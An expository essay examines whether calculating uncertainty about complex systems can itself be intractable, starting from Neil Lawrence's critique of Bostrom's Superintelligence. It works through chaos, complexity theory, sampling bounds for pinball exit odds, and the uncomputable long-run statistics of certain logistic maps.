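# Whether Uncertainty About Complex Systems Can Itself Be Too Hard to Compute

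## The claim that uncertainty itself can be too hard to compute

Uncertainty quantification means calculating how probable each possible outcome of a system is, or finding a range that the outcome must fall in. Engineers do this for dams, and insurers do it for storms. People usually turn to it when they can't make a firm prediction. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town three Saturdays from now, but anyone with the town's rainfall records can estimate the probability. In 2016 the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence suggested that for a complex system, even calculating the uncertainty may take more computing than anyone could supply.

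Lawrence made the argument in a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human ability at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom's concerns extend thirty years or more into the future. Lawrence complained that the book makes little use of uncertainty, so its imagined machines seem to act with complete confidence in their forecasts. Lawrence's passage on prediction is only a few paragraphs long, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

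### Lawrence's argument, step by step

Lawrence defines intelligence as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. Knowing how much energy a decision will save requires predicting its consequences, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially the further ahead one looks, so no planner can simulate the world in full. Planners therefore have to use simplified models, or abstractions, that keep only what matters for the purpose. Lawrence gives the example of weather and climate forecasters, who use different models of the same physical system because they look different distances ahead.

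The things a model leaves out still affect the real system, so the system diverges from the model in ways that nobody can determine from the model alone. Lawrence calls this model uncertainty. Model error, meaning the unknown difference between a model and the system it represents, is a more convenient term because it distinguishes this problem from uncertainty about the system's starting state.

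As the model runs forward, the error accumulates. Lawrence writes that beyond some point things become "too misty to compute any more", and more computing power does not help because uncertainty dominates. But he then says that reducing model uncertainty requires exponentially greater computation, which implies that more computing does help, though very inefficiently. The two statements are more compatible than they seem, given how errors grow.

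Lawrence then says that one might try to handle the uncertainty by quantifying it, "but even this can prove intractable". From this, Lawrence concludes that intelligence must saturate somewhere.

Anyone who has run a long forecast will recognise the earlier steps. The last step is a different kind of claim, and Lawrence offers no theorem or worked example for it. The phrase "can prove" also makes the claim weak, since a single system whose uncertainty is too hard to quantify would make it true. To limit a superintelligence, the claim would have to hold for the systems a planner cares about and the kind of estimate a planner needs. Testing that on particular systems requires a more precise definition of "quantifying".

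### Five tasks that "quantifying" covers

One example is a river that runs through a town, and a computer model of that river. Someone quantifying the uncertainty about the river might be doing any of the following.

1. Estimating the odds at a fixed future time. How likely is the water to stand above four metres at noon next Tuesday?
2. Estimating the odds of a very rare event. How likely is a flood that overtops the town wall, if such a flood comes perhaps once in ten thousand years?
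3. Finding the long-run distribution, meaning the share of time that a system spends in each region of its states over an unlimited run. What fraction of all time does the river spend above four metres?
4. Conditioning, which means revising probabilities in the light of observed evidence. The gauge at the bridge has jumped half a metre in an hour. How likely is it now that a sluice upstream has failed?
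5. Bounding, which means proving a limit that the outcome cannot exceed. If no more than 200 millimetres of rain falls, how high can the water possibly rise, whatever pattern the rain takes?

These questions differ in how well simulation can answer them, even though they look similar. For next Tuesday's water level, a forecaster can often use forward sampling, which means running the model many times from randomly drawn starting states and counting the outcomes. The same method is slow for the question about the town wall, because a once-in-ten-thousand-years flood occurs on average once in ten thousand simulated years. The long-run distribution describes an unlimited run, but every actual run is finite, so the forecaster has to know when to stop. Conditioning means reasoning backwards from an effect to its possible causes, and most simulated runs will not contain the half-metre jump, so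 they cannot help explain it. Sampling even a million storms cannot prove a bound, because a storm that was not sampled might exceed it.

Proving that one of these tasks is hard therefore does not establish whether the others are. For example, a proof that the highest possible flood is hard to find does not show whether the odds of a flood on Tuesday are hard to compute.

Model error is a sixth difficulty, and it comes from missing information rather than from the limits of computing. The five questions are all about the model. A forecaster may answer every one of them perfectly and still be wrong about the river, because the channel has silted up since the last survey. No further calculation with the model will reveal the silt. Somebody has to measure the river or compare past forecasts with what the water did. Lawrence's passage conflates this shortage of information with the shortage of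 computing power, which is much of why his claim is hard to judge.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The best-known reason why long forecasts fail is chaos. In a chaotic system small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time. If the forecaster's initial error is δ, then after a time t the error is about δ × e^(λt), where the number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast neighbouring states move apart. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

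T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

If the tolerance is about as wide as the system's ordinary swings, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of the system's actual state is no better than its long-run averages. The formula is approximate, since λ is an average and errors stop growing exponentially once they are large, but it is good enough to show the pattern.

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. Take a system with λ equal to 1 per day, a tolerance of 1 unit and an initial error of a thousandth of a unit. The horizon is ln(1,000), or 6.9 days. If instruments become a thousand times better, the initial error falls to a millionth of a unit and the horizon becomes ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 days. Another thousandfold improvement takes it to 20.7 days. Each such improvement adds the same 6.9 days, however good the instruments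 already were. A forecast 100 days ahead would need an initial error of about 4 × 10^-44 units, and no instrument comes near that precision.

A computer can easily handle numbers far longer than those 44 decimal places. A forecaster who knows the equations exactly lacks only precise knowledge of the starting state, and the arithmetic takes comparatively little computation. So chaos alone is a poor argument for Lawrence's last step. It explains why the forecaster needs probabilities, but doesn't show whether they are hard to calculate.

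Model error also limits how far ahead a forecast can reach. Suppose the forecaster in the same example knows the starting state perfectly, but the model is slightly wrong and adds a new error of a thousandth of a unit each day. These errors grow like any others, and their total reaches the tolerance after 6.9 days, the same as before, so perfect measurement does not extend the forecast. A model a thousand times more accurate would add another 6.9 days. If the computing needed to run a model rises in proportion to its accuracy, each extra week or so of foresight requires a thousand times as much computing. Lawrence's two sentences are therefore consistent. More computing does help, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the horizon, so for a planner with any realistic budget it soon stops being worth the expense.

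### Kinds of computational hardness

Whether the uncertainty itself is hard to calculate is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. For a problem of size n, a running time of n² or n³ is polynomial and usually manageable. A running time of 2^n is exponential and doubles each time n grows by one. In the sense relevant to Lawrence's claim, a problem is intractable if it has no known polynomial-time algorithm and probably none is possible.

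Most of the definitions can be illustrated with one puzzle, known as 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as n on/off switches with a list of rules. Each rule lists positions for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its listed position. For example, a rule might require that switch 4 be on, switch 7 be off, or switch 9 be on. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. The obvious method is to try all 2^n settings, but 100 switches have about 10^30 settings, too many for any computer to check.

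The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the applied mathematician Cook (2026) points out that the switch puzzle is in P if no rule mentions more than two switches. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the puzzle with three switches per rule.

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. 3-SAT is NP-hard. Bounding problems often resemble it, because they involve searching for one disastrous combination among a vast number of harmless ones.

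The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") covers problems of counting solutions and is the class closest to probability. Dias and Lima give a small example with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules, so if a fair coin decides each switch, the probability that both rules hold is 5/8. Computing such a probability exactly is equivalent to counting solutions, and for n switches this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in the class. It is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, since knowing the count immediately tells you whether it is zero.

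PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting, because a computer can check the settings one at a time and keep a tally. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is a two-player version of the puzzle. The players take turns setting switches, one trying to satisfy all the rules and the other trying to break at least one. The problem is to decide whether the player trying to satisfy the rules can force a win.

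Uncomputable quantities are harder than all of these, because no program can calculate them to arbitrary accuracy, however long it runs. Some probabilities are uncomputable, such as the chance that a computer program generated symbol by symbol from coin tosses eventually stops. This chance is a definite number between 0 and 1, but no program can work out its digits one after another, because doing so would solve the halting problem, the task of telling for any program whether it ever stops.

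All the hardness labels describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard because of instances that a forecaster may never meet. Cook notes that one can often do better than exhaustive search on a particular problem. Dias and Lima give an example with 100 switches that fall into two groups of 50, where no rule involves switches from both groups. One can count the good settings for each group and multiply the counts, which means trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100, about 560 trillion times fewer. Real systems often have structure of this kind, with parts that barely affect one another. One has to study a particular river or economy to find out whether it has enough of this structure, because the complexity class of the general problem doesn't determine that.

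The accuracy that the forecaster wants matters just as much. Suppose again that coins set the switches. Ten thousand random settings are enough to estimate the probability that all the rules hold to within about a percentage point, however many switches there are. If each rule mentions at most some fixed number of switches, an algorithm can decide with certainty, in time proportional to the size of the puzzle, whether the probability is at least one half. The method works for other simple fractions too, but it cannot find the exact value, which is #P-hard to compute. Telling a probability of zero from a probability of 2^-100 is also hard. It is as hard as 3-SAT, because it amounts to asking whether any setting satisfies all the rules. This is the rare-event task in its purest form, and it can be NP-hard even for a system in which the probabilities of common events take seconds to estimate.

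### What hardness means in December 2026

NP-hardness is evidence of intractability only if P and NP are different classes, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The question remained open in autumn 2026 even as AI systems settled many of the field's other open problems. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in early October, Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, noted that they did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". Because the question is still open, the thousands of existing NP-hardness results mean what they did before. If a forecasting problem is NP-hard, a fast method for every instance of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

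Researchers used to be able to strengthen an NP-hardness result with little extra work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) time for some fixed ε above zero, as if an algorithm always had to try every setting of a fixed fraction of the variables. NP-hardness alone doesn't imply this. In hundreds of papers, researchers used the hypothesis to go from "NP-hard" to "takes exponential time" for a great many problems.

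On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. The new algorithms run in time 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but only slightly. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) confirms that both algorithms also count the satisfying settings, which refutes the counting version of the hypothesis too. Even the exact probability in the coin-and-switch puzzle can therefore be computed in less than exponential time.

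Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with the same three switches. The two rules share switch 2, so the puzzle does not split into independent parts. The method changes the second rule so that, in place of switch 2, it reads (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, where T is a number that can be varied. The scores of all eight settings then add up to 5 − 2T. At T = 0 the sum is 5, the true count, but the rules still share switch 2. At T = 1 the second rule uses only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two smaller ones with three solutions and one solution, whose product is 3. The line has a slope of −2, so moving from T = 1 back to T = 0 raises the sum from 3 to 5. For large puzzles the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs its values at several settings of T, together with slopes and higher rates of change, which take the most computation. OpenAI's construction keeps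 the total computation just below exponential.

None of this makes any actual calculation faster. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's sharpest proof. They found that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, it guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. Anthropic's algorithm does better but is still impractical. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved it for counting in puzzles with as many rules as switches, but it still overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^420 rules, or 10^126. For comparison, the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that a broad family of algorithms built on the same plan cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches.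 Both companies state in their papers that the algorithms are not meant to be run. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field.

Knowing that a problem is NP-hard no longer indicates whether it has a subexponential algorithm. It is now false to say that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and the same is true of problems that translate into 3-SAT without growing much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several of these, including vertex cover, the problem of choosing a small set of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. No such speed-up is known if the chosen points must also form one connected piece. The natural translation then needs about n log n switches, and the extra factor of log n cancels the speed-up.

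Brunner and colleagues propose using an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out solving the switch puzzle in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the lower bounds built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survive under this conjecture, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, and they state a matching conjecture for counting. The practical difference is slight, because 2^(n^0.9) is already about 2^251,000 for a million switches. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also a conjecture, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which it would replace, stood for 27 years.

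A theorem about exact counting now also shows hardness without relying on a conjecture, although it covers only one style of calculation. In November 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. The proof concerns the permanent, which is closely related to the determinant from school mathematics. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, the determinant of a two-by-two table is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables of zeros and ones, the permanent counts the ways of matching every row to a column of its own, a #P-hard problem. The model proved that no procedure built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. The theorem does not cover programs that also inspect or rearrange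 the digits of their numbers, as ordinary computer programs can.

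## Pinball: an unpredictable path with odds that are easy to estimate

Pinball is simple enough to work out both how quickly a forecast of the ball's path fails and how much computing it takes to estimate its odds. In an analysis for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger (2023) used a simplified version of the game to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap L of 5 centimetres between each pair. The ball travels in straight lines at constant speed and loses no energy when it bounces. The player tries to keep it from escaping through one of the three gaps for as long as possible.

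### How an atom-sized error grows to the size of a disk

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. If the surface at the point of impact is tilted by an angle θ from head-on, then b = R sin θ. The ball bounces off at the same angle it arrives at, so it leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on.

Now suppose that a second ball arrives on a parallel line, a tiny distance db further from the centre. It hits a spot where the tilt differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and it leaves in a direction that differs by 2dθ. Both balls must then travel at least the distance L to reach another disk. By that time the distance between their paths is at least

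L × 2dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

Twelve bounces multiply an initial error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Prediction actually fails after slightly fewer bounces, because Heninger's figure leaves out the distance that already separated the two paths and any angle between them. With both included, the error of a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks grows by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce, and an atom-sized error reaches a disk's radius after about ten bounces.

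Better measurement helps very little, because the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as the length of a forecast does for any chaotic system. At Heninger's fivefold rate, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. A thousandfold improvement in precision adds ln(1,000)/ln(5), or about four bounces. Another thousandfold improvement adds about four more, but requires placing the ball to within about the width of an atom.

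Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, since fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But a steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for an object that heavy the trade-off matters only at around 10^-17 metres, so the width of an atom is better understood as a limit of engineering. The correction makes little practical difference, because ten million times more precision extends the prediction by only about ten bounces.

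### Estimating the odds of each exit

A forecaster who can't predict the ball's path might still want to know how likely it is to leave by the left-hand gap. At first, estimating those odds looks just as hopeless. *Basins of Attraction* (2025), a review of how starting states map to outcomes, describes a three-disk table with narrower gaps, for which researchers coloured each starting state by the exit the ball takes. The borders between the colours are fractal, so they stay intricate at every magnification. They also have the Wada property, which means that every point on the border of one colour is also on the borders of all the others. If a ball starts near such a point, a tiny nudge may send it out of any of the exits.

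Forward sampling can estimate the probability that the ball leaves by the left-hand gap without a map of these borders. The forecaster draws a starting position and direction at random from the distribution that describes real launches, simulates the ball until it escapes, and records which gap it left by. After N runs, the share of balls that left by the left-hand gap is the estimate.

The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Count each run as 1 if the ball leaves by the left-hand gap and 0 if it doesn't. For quantities between 0 and 1, the inequality as given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* says that the total over N runs misses its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2t²/N). An error of ε in the estimated share is an error of Nε in the total,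 so the chance of an error that large is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). If the forecaster will accept a chance δ of missing by more than ε, then it is enough to have

N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives about 18,400 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number, but reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point at 95% confidence takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1.84 million.

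The number of variables in the model does not appear in the formula, just as the number of switches did not matter when coins set them. Each run takes longer in a bigger model, usually in rough proportion to its size, but the forecaster never has to work through all the model's possible states. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason why engineers use sampling to check the reliability of large systems.

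They also show that a more exact calculation, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees the same confidence with fewer runs than the formula requires. For probabilities near one half, about 10,000 runs are enough. One popular shortcut, the standard textbook margin of error, assumes a bell curve and misses the true value more often than it should for many probabilities. The guarantee can also fail if the forecaster checks the margin after every run and stops as soon as it looks narrow enough.

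### Why chaos does not spoil the estimate

The derivation doesn't require the simulated ball to follow any real ball's path, only that each run be an independent draw with the right probability of ending at the left-hand gap. If a microscopic error sends one ball left instead of right, a similar error elsewhere will usually send another ball right instead of left, so the share ending at the left-hand gap hardly changes. *Pinball scattering*, a study of the same three disks, describes measurements of single balls as very sensitive to small disturbances, and averages such as the mean time a ball spends among the disks as much more robust.

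Rounding errors grow like any other error, but keeping them small takes little computation. About one extra decimal digit per bounce is usually enough to keep the simulated path accurate, so a 1,000-bounce path needs only about 1,000 digits.

For the three disks, mathematicians can calculate some of the odds without sampling. ChaosBook (2012), an online graduate textbook on chaos, uses the same game to introduce the method. The share of balls still among the disks after time t falls exponentially, as e^(−γt). For disks of radius 1 with centres 6 apart and a ball of speed 1, the textbook gives γ to 31 digits, beginning 0.41033. The calculation uses paths that repeat forever, such as the path back and forth between two disks or the triangle around all three. Longer paths closely follow combinations of these short ones, so they add only small corrections. Three short paths are enough to give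 the first three or four digits of γ.

This calculation uses the rate at which errors grow along each repeating path. On Heninger's table, an error grows by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce on the back-and-forth path and 8.3 on the triangle. Faster growth means that fewer neighbouring balls stay close to the path, and to a first approximation the share of balls that survive each further bounce is 1/6.9 + 1/8.3, or about 27%. Most randomly launched balls therefore leave within a bounce or two, long before a small error matters. The same growth rates that make a long forecast of the path impossible can thus be used to estimate the odds of a long stay. Unlike forward sampling, though, the method works only for systems with few important variables, and ChaosBook acknowledges that it fails for strongly turbulent ones.

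Strong chaos can make some questions about probability easier. Bunimovich and Kovalenko (2025), in *For how long time evolution of chaotic or random systems can be predicted*, studied chaotic systems that behave exactly like repeated throws of a fair die or coin. Escaping through a given small hole corresponds to the first appearance of a specific pattern, such as four heads in a row. For patterns of four coin tosses, they can rank the holes by the probability that the system first escapes through each at a given step. The ranking holds for the first 16 steps, changes between steps 16 and 22, and is reversed from then on. For smaller holes, which correspond to longer patterns, the first ranking lasts exponentially longer.

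Pinball therefore shows that an unpredictable path does not always mean the odds are too hard to compute. Even with the best realistic instruments, we can't forecast a single ball's path much past a dozen bounces, but an ordinary computer can estimate the exit odds to within a percentage point in well under a second.

### Where sampling becomes expensive

The guarantee of accuracy to within one percentage point is of little use for rare events. Suppose the forecaster wants the probability that a ball stays for ten or eleven bounces. If 27% of balls survive each bounce, the answer is around one in a million. A sample of 18,400 runs will almost certainly contain no such ball, so the estimate will be zero. That is within one percentage point of the truth, but the estimate would almost certainly also be zero if the true probability were one in a billion.

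A more useful target is an error of 10% of the probability itself. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, gives the standard deviation of a single run divided by its mean as √((1−p)/p), where p is the probability of the event. For p = 10^-6 this ratio is about 1,000. Averaging over N runs divides it by √N, so reaching 0.1 takes 100 million runs. Those runs will contain about 100 long-staying balls, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%. This is one standard error, so the estimate will be within 10% of the true probability about two times in three. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, the forecaster needs nearly 400 million runs.

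A pinball simulation can be run 100 million times in a few minutes. If each run takes an hour, as it can in a detailed model of a river or a storm, 100 million runs take more than 11,000 years of computer time. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the length of the stay, because each extra bounce makes the event nearly four times rarer.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating the rare event more often than it would really happen and then correcting for the difference. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the correction. If the forecaster draws starting states from a distribution q instead of the true distribution p, each occurrence of the event counts as p/q instead of 1. Suppose that one launch in a million falls in a narrow band of angles, and that only those balls stay for a long time. The forecaster could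 draw half of all launches from the band, which makes them 500,000 times too common, and count each as 1/500,000. The average still comes to one in a million, but about 100 runs now give the 10% accuracy that would otherwise take 100 million.

However, the forecaster has to know where the band is. On the pinball table, the balls that survive n bounces after leaving a given disk start from 2^n separate thin strips, so for ten bounces the forecaster has to find 1,024 strips. A poor guess increases the number of runs required, which grows exponentially with the mismatch between the chosen distribution and the ideal one, according to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025). A guess that omits some of the strips gives an answer that is too low, and the output may not show the error.

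In chaotic systems, a forecaster can sometimes find the strips by using the known rate at which errors grow. *Importance Sampling of Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (Leitão, Lopes and Altmann, 2017) describes a method that moves from one starting state to another nearby, using a rule that makes long stays come up much more often than they would by chance. The method shrinks each move according to the rate of error growth, so that the new path follows the old one for most of its length before diverging. In tests on simple chaotic systems, the number of steps needed to reach a long stay grew roughly as the square or cube of its length, whereas with plain sampling it grew exponentially. With no information about the system, the method did no better than plain sampling. A follow-up, *Taming chaos to sample rare events* (2019), found that the method also breaks down in some systems that mix chaotic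 and regular regions, because it rejects too many of the proposed moves.

Splitting is an alternative that breaks the rare event into stages. If a one-in-a-million event consists of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last, the forecaster can run 5,400 simulations of the first stage, make copies of the successful ones, run 5,400 of the second stage from those copies, and so on. Multiplying the six success rates gives the probability to within about 10%, under ideal conditions, after some 32,000 short runs. (Copies of a pinball also need slightly different nudges, or they would all follow the same path.)

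This again requires advance knowledge of how to score each state by its closeness to the rare event. For pinball, the number of bounces so far may be enough. For other systems, the score is harder to choose. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that fails too late for an inspection to catch the fault but before the emergency in which it is needed. If the score ignores this timing, the method will copy the wrong runs.

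### Assumptions behind the estimate

None of these error margins includes model error. A real pinball table differs from Heninger's because it slopes, has friction, and has bumpers that kick the ball. Precise odds from 18,400 perfect simulations of Heninger's table therefore may not apply to a real one.

The distribution of starting states also has to be right. If it misplaces 5% of the launches, the estimated odds can be wrong by up to five percentage points, and more runs will not reduce that error. Chaos lessens the problem for balls that stay a long time, because repeated bounces mix the starting states so thoroughly that smooth changes in the launch distribution should hardly affect their odds. But most balls leave before much mixing happens.

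Finally, each simulation has to end. In pinball, the forecaster can stop every simulation after 50 bounces with almost no loss of accuracy, because the chance that a ball stays in play that long is below 10^-28. A question about a system's long-run distribution has no such stopping point, and Hoeffding's inequality does not determine how long a simulation must run to give the right answer.

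## The logistic map: long-run odds that no program can compute, and the effect of noise

For some systems no calculation reveals how long a simulation must run before its averages become reliable. One of the simplest is the logistic map, a one-line formula that ecologists use as a toy model of an animal population. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, work out

f(x) = ax(1 − x),

and feed the result back in as the new x. The number a lies between 0 and 4 and never changes. In the ecological version, x is the population as a fraction of some maximum, and a measures how fast the animals breed.

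If a is 3.2 and x starts at 0.5, the next values are 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995 and 0.5129, and from then on x alternates between roughly 0.799 and 0.513. If a is 4, the map is chaotic. When x starts at 0.3, the next eight values are 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321, 0.872 and 0.448, and the sequence never repeats. A start at 0.301 gives similar values at first, but the eighth is 0.719 instead of 0.448.

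The long-run distribution gives the share of an unlimited run that x spends in each region. For a = 3.2, x spends half its time at each of the two values. For a = 4, the share of time below any level x is exactly (2/π) arcsin √x. The sequence spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. Almost every starting point gives these shares. A starting point chosen at random has zero chance of being an exception, such as x = 0, which never moves. As in the pinball example, the odds at a = 4 are easy to compute even though the path is unpredictable.

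### The theorem

Rojas and Yampolsky (2019), in *How to Lose at Monte Carlo*, proved that for some values of the logistic map's parameter a, almost every starting point leads to the same long-run distribution of x, but no program can compute it. To compute the distribution, a program would have to take any interval and any tolerance, and give the long-run share of time x spends in that interval to within that tolerance. For these values of a, every program gives a wrong answer or never finishes for some inputs.

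The theorem is surprising because the long-run distribution exists, only one such distribution matters, and the program can read as many digits of a as it likes, spending only the time needed to read them. Rojas and Yampolsky had earlier shown that a program can always compute the attractor of a logistic map, meaning the set of states that typical sequences approach, and that for almost every a it can do so in polynomial time. For these maps, a program can therefore compute the region where x ends up but not how much of its time x spends in each part of that region, even though researchers usually assume that statistics are the easier part of a chaotic system.

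Rojas and Yampolsky presented this first version at the STOC computer science conference in 2020. It showed that uncountably many such values of a exist but gave no way to find one. There are only countably many programs, so for nearly all of those values no program can print the digits of a. One could therefore object that the result was a curiosity about systems nobody can specify.

Rojas and Yampolsky (2025) removed that objection in *Ulam Meets Turing*. They constructed values of a that a program can calculate to any accuracy, so finite code specifies the whole system. The system's long-run distribution is still uncomputable, and computing it is exactly as hard as solving the halting problem.

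In *Dynamics and Abstract Computability* (2009), Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas had already built a system on the same interval with an uncomputable long-run distribution. They designed it to have that property, whereas the logistic map is a textbook formula with a single adjustable number.

### How to hide the halting problem in one number

The proof starts with periodic orbits. An orbit is the sequence of values that follows from a starting point, and it is periodic if it repeats forever. Rojas and Yampolsky use the map that applies f three times. For a above about 3.857, an interval around 0.5 contains two separate pieces, left and right, and this map stretches each piece across the whole interval. So for any sequence of lefts and rights, some point visits the pieces in that order. Each repeating sequence, such as left-right-left-right, belongs to exactly one periodic orbit. This gives an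 infinite list of periodic orbits, which a program can number and locate.

These orbits are unstable, so a nearby point's distance from the orbit grows by a roughly constant factor on each circuit. If the factor is 2, a point that lands 2^-1000 away from the orbit takes about 1,000 circuits to move away. A visit can therefore last any length of time if the point lands close enough.

The value of a determines where an orbit lands. Rojas and Yampolsky follow the orbit that starts at 0.5 because, in their construction, almost every other orbit spends the same share of its time in each region in the long run. They adjust a so that this orbit lands extremely close to a chosen periodic orbit and stays there for a long time. A much smaller adjustment, to later digits of a, then determines where the orbit goes next and barely disturbs the first visit.

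By repeating this, they can set the share of time spent near each periodic orbit. For 70% near one orbit and 30% near another, they can arrange for 7k steps near the first and 3k near the second in round k. As the rounds get longer, the trips between the two take up a vanishing fraction of the time, so the shares settle at 70% and 30%. The technique dates to work by Stewart Johnson in 1987 and by Franz Hofbauer and Gerhard Keller in 1990, and it also works for an infinite list of periodic orbits.

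The next step is to choose shares that encode whether each computer program eventually halts. This question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case. In a numbered list of all programs, program n gets a share of 2^-n, so the first gets half the time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Its whole share goes to periodic orbit number 2n if the program eventually halts, and to orbit number 2n − 1 if it runs forever.

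Nobody can know in advance which programs halt, but Rojas and Yampolsky can calculate a without knowing. They start with a value that puts every share on the odd-numbered orbits, as if no program ever halted, and then run all the programs side by side. Whenever one halts, they change a by a tiny amount, which moves that program's share to the even-numbered orbit and leaves the other shares unchanged. Each change confines a to an interval at most half as wide as the one before, so a program can calculate a to any desired accuracy.

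If some program could compute the long-run distribution, one could use it to calculate the time spent at orbit 2n to within a quarter of 2^-n, and so determine whether program n halts. No program can solve the halting problem, so none can compute the distribution.

The 2020 proof used the same periodic orbits but ended with a game between a player who controls the digits of a and all the programs that might compute the distribution. The first program reads some digits and eventually outputs the time share of a particular periodic orbit. By then it has read only finitely many digits, and later digits can always change the long-run distribution. The player therefore alters those later digits to make the output wrong, then does the same to each remaining program in turn.

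### What the theorem leaves within reach

Forward sampling goes wrong on these maps because every simulation has to stop. Suppose that program 3 runs for 10^100 steps and then halts. Any feasible simulation will find x spending an eighth of its time near orbit 5, and that figure will look settled. In the long run, x spends that eighth of its time near orbit 6 instead. More runs would not help, because 18,400 simulations from different starting points would nearly all give the same wrong answer. No program can calculate a safe run length either, because a program that could would solve the halting problem.

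The theorem does not apply to the odds at a fixed time. Forward sampling estimates how likely x is to be above 0.9 after exactly 1,000 steps, with the usual guarantee. As in pinball, a little extra precision per step keeps rounding errors small.

Even for the long run, the theorem implies little about rough answers. The first seven programs on the list control all but 2^-7 of the time, or about 0.8%, so a forecaster who is content with accuracy to one percentage point needs to know only which of those seven halt. In a natural numbering, they are so short that a person could tell by reading them. If the first program on the list instead searched for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, even a rough answer would require settling the conjecture. But that is the difficulty of one particular problem. Uncomputability means that no single method works at every level of accuracy, and planners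 don't need a method that does.

### How common such maps are

Rojas and Yampolsky describe their examples as rare among logistic maps. The mathematician Mikhail Lyubich proved that if someone picks a at random between 0 and 4, the map behaves in one of two ways with probability 1. Either a stable cycle attracts almost every orbit, as it does for a = 3.2, or the orbit of 0.5 wanders chaotically and comes arbitrarily close to every point in a finite set of intervals. Both cases have a positive probability.

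Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, used this division to study a related question. The orbit of 0.5 can be written as a sequence, with a 0 for each point below 0.5 and a 1 for every other point. The question is whether a given pattern of zeros and ones ever appears in that sequence. This is undecidable for some computable values of a, all of which give chaotic maps. But for almost every a, a program that can read the digits of a can answer the question in polynomial time.

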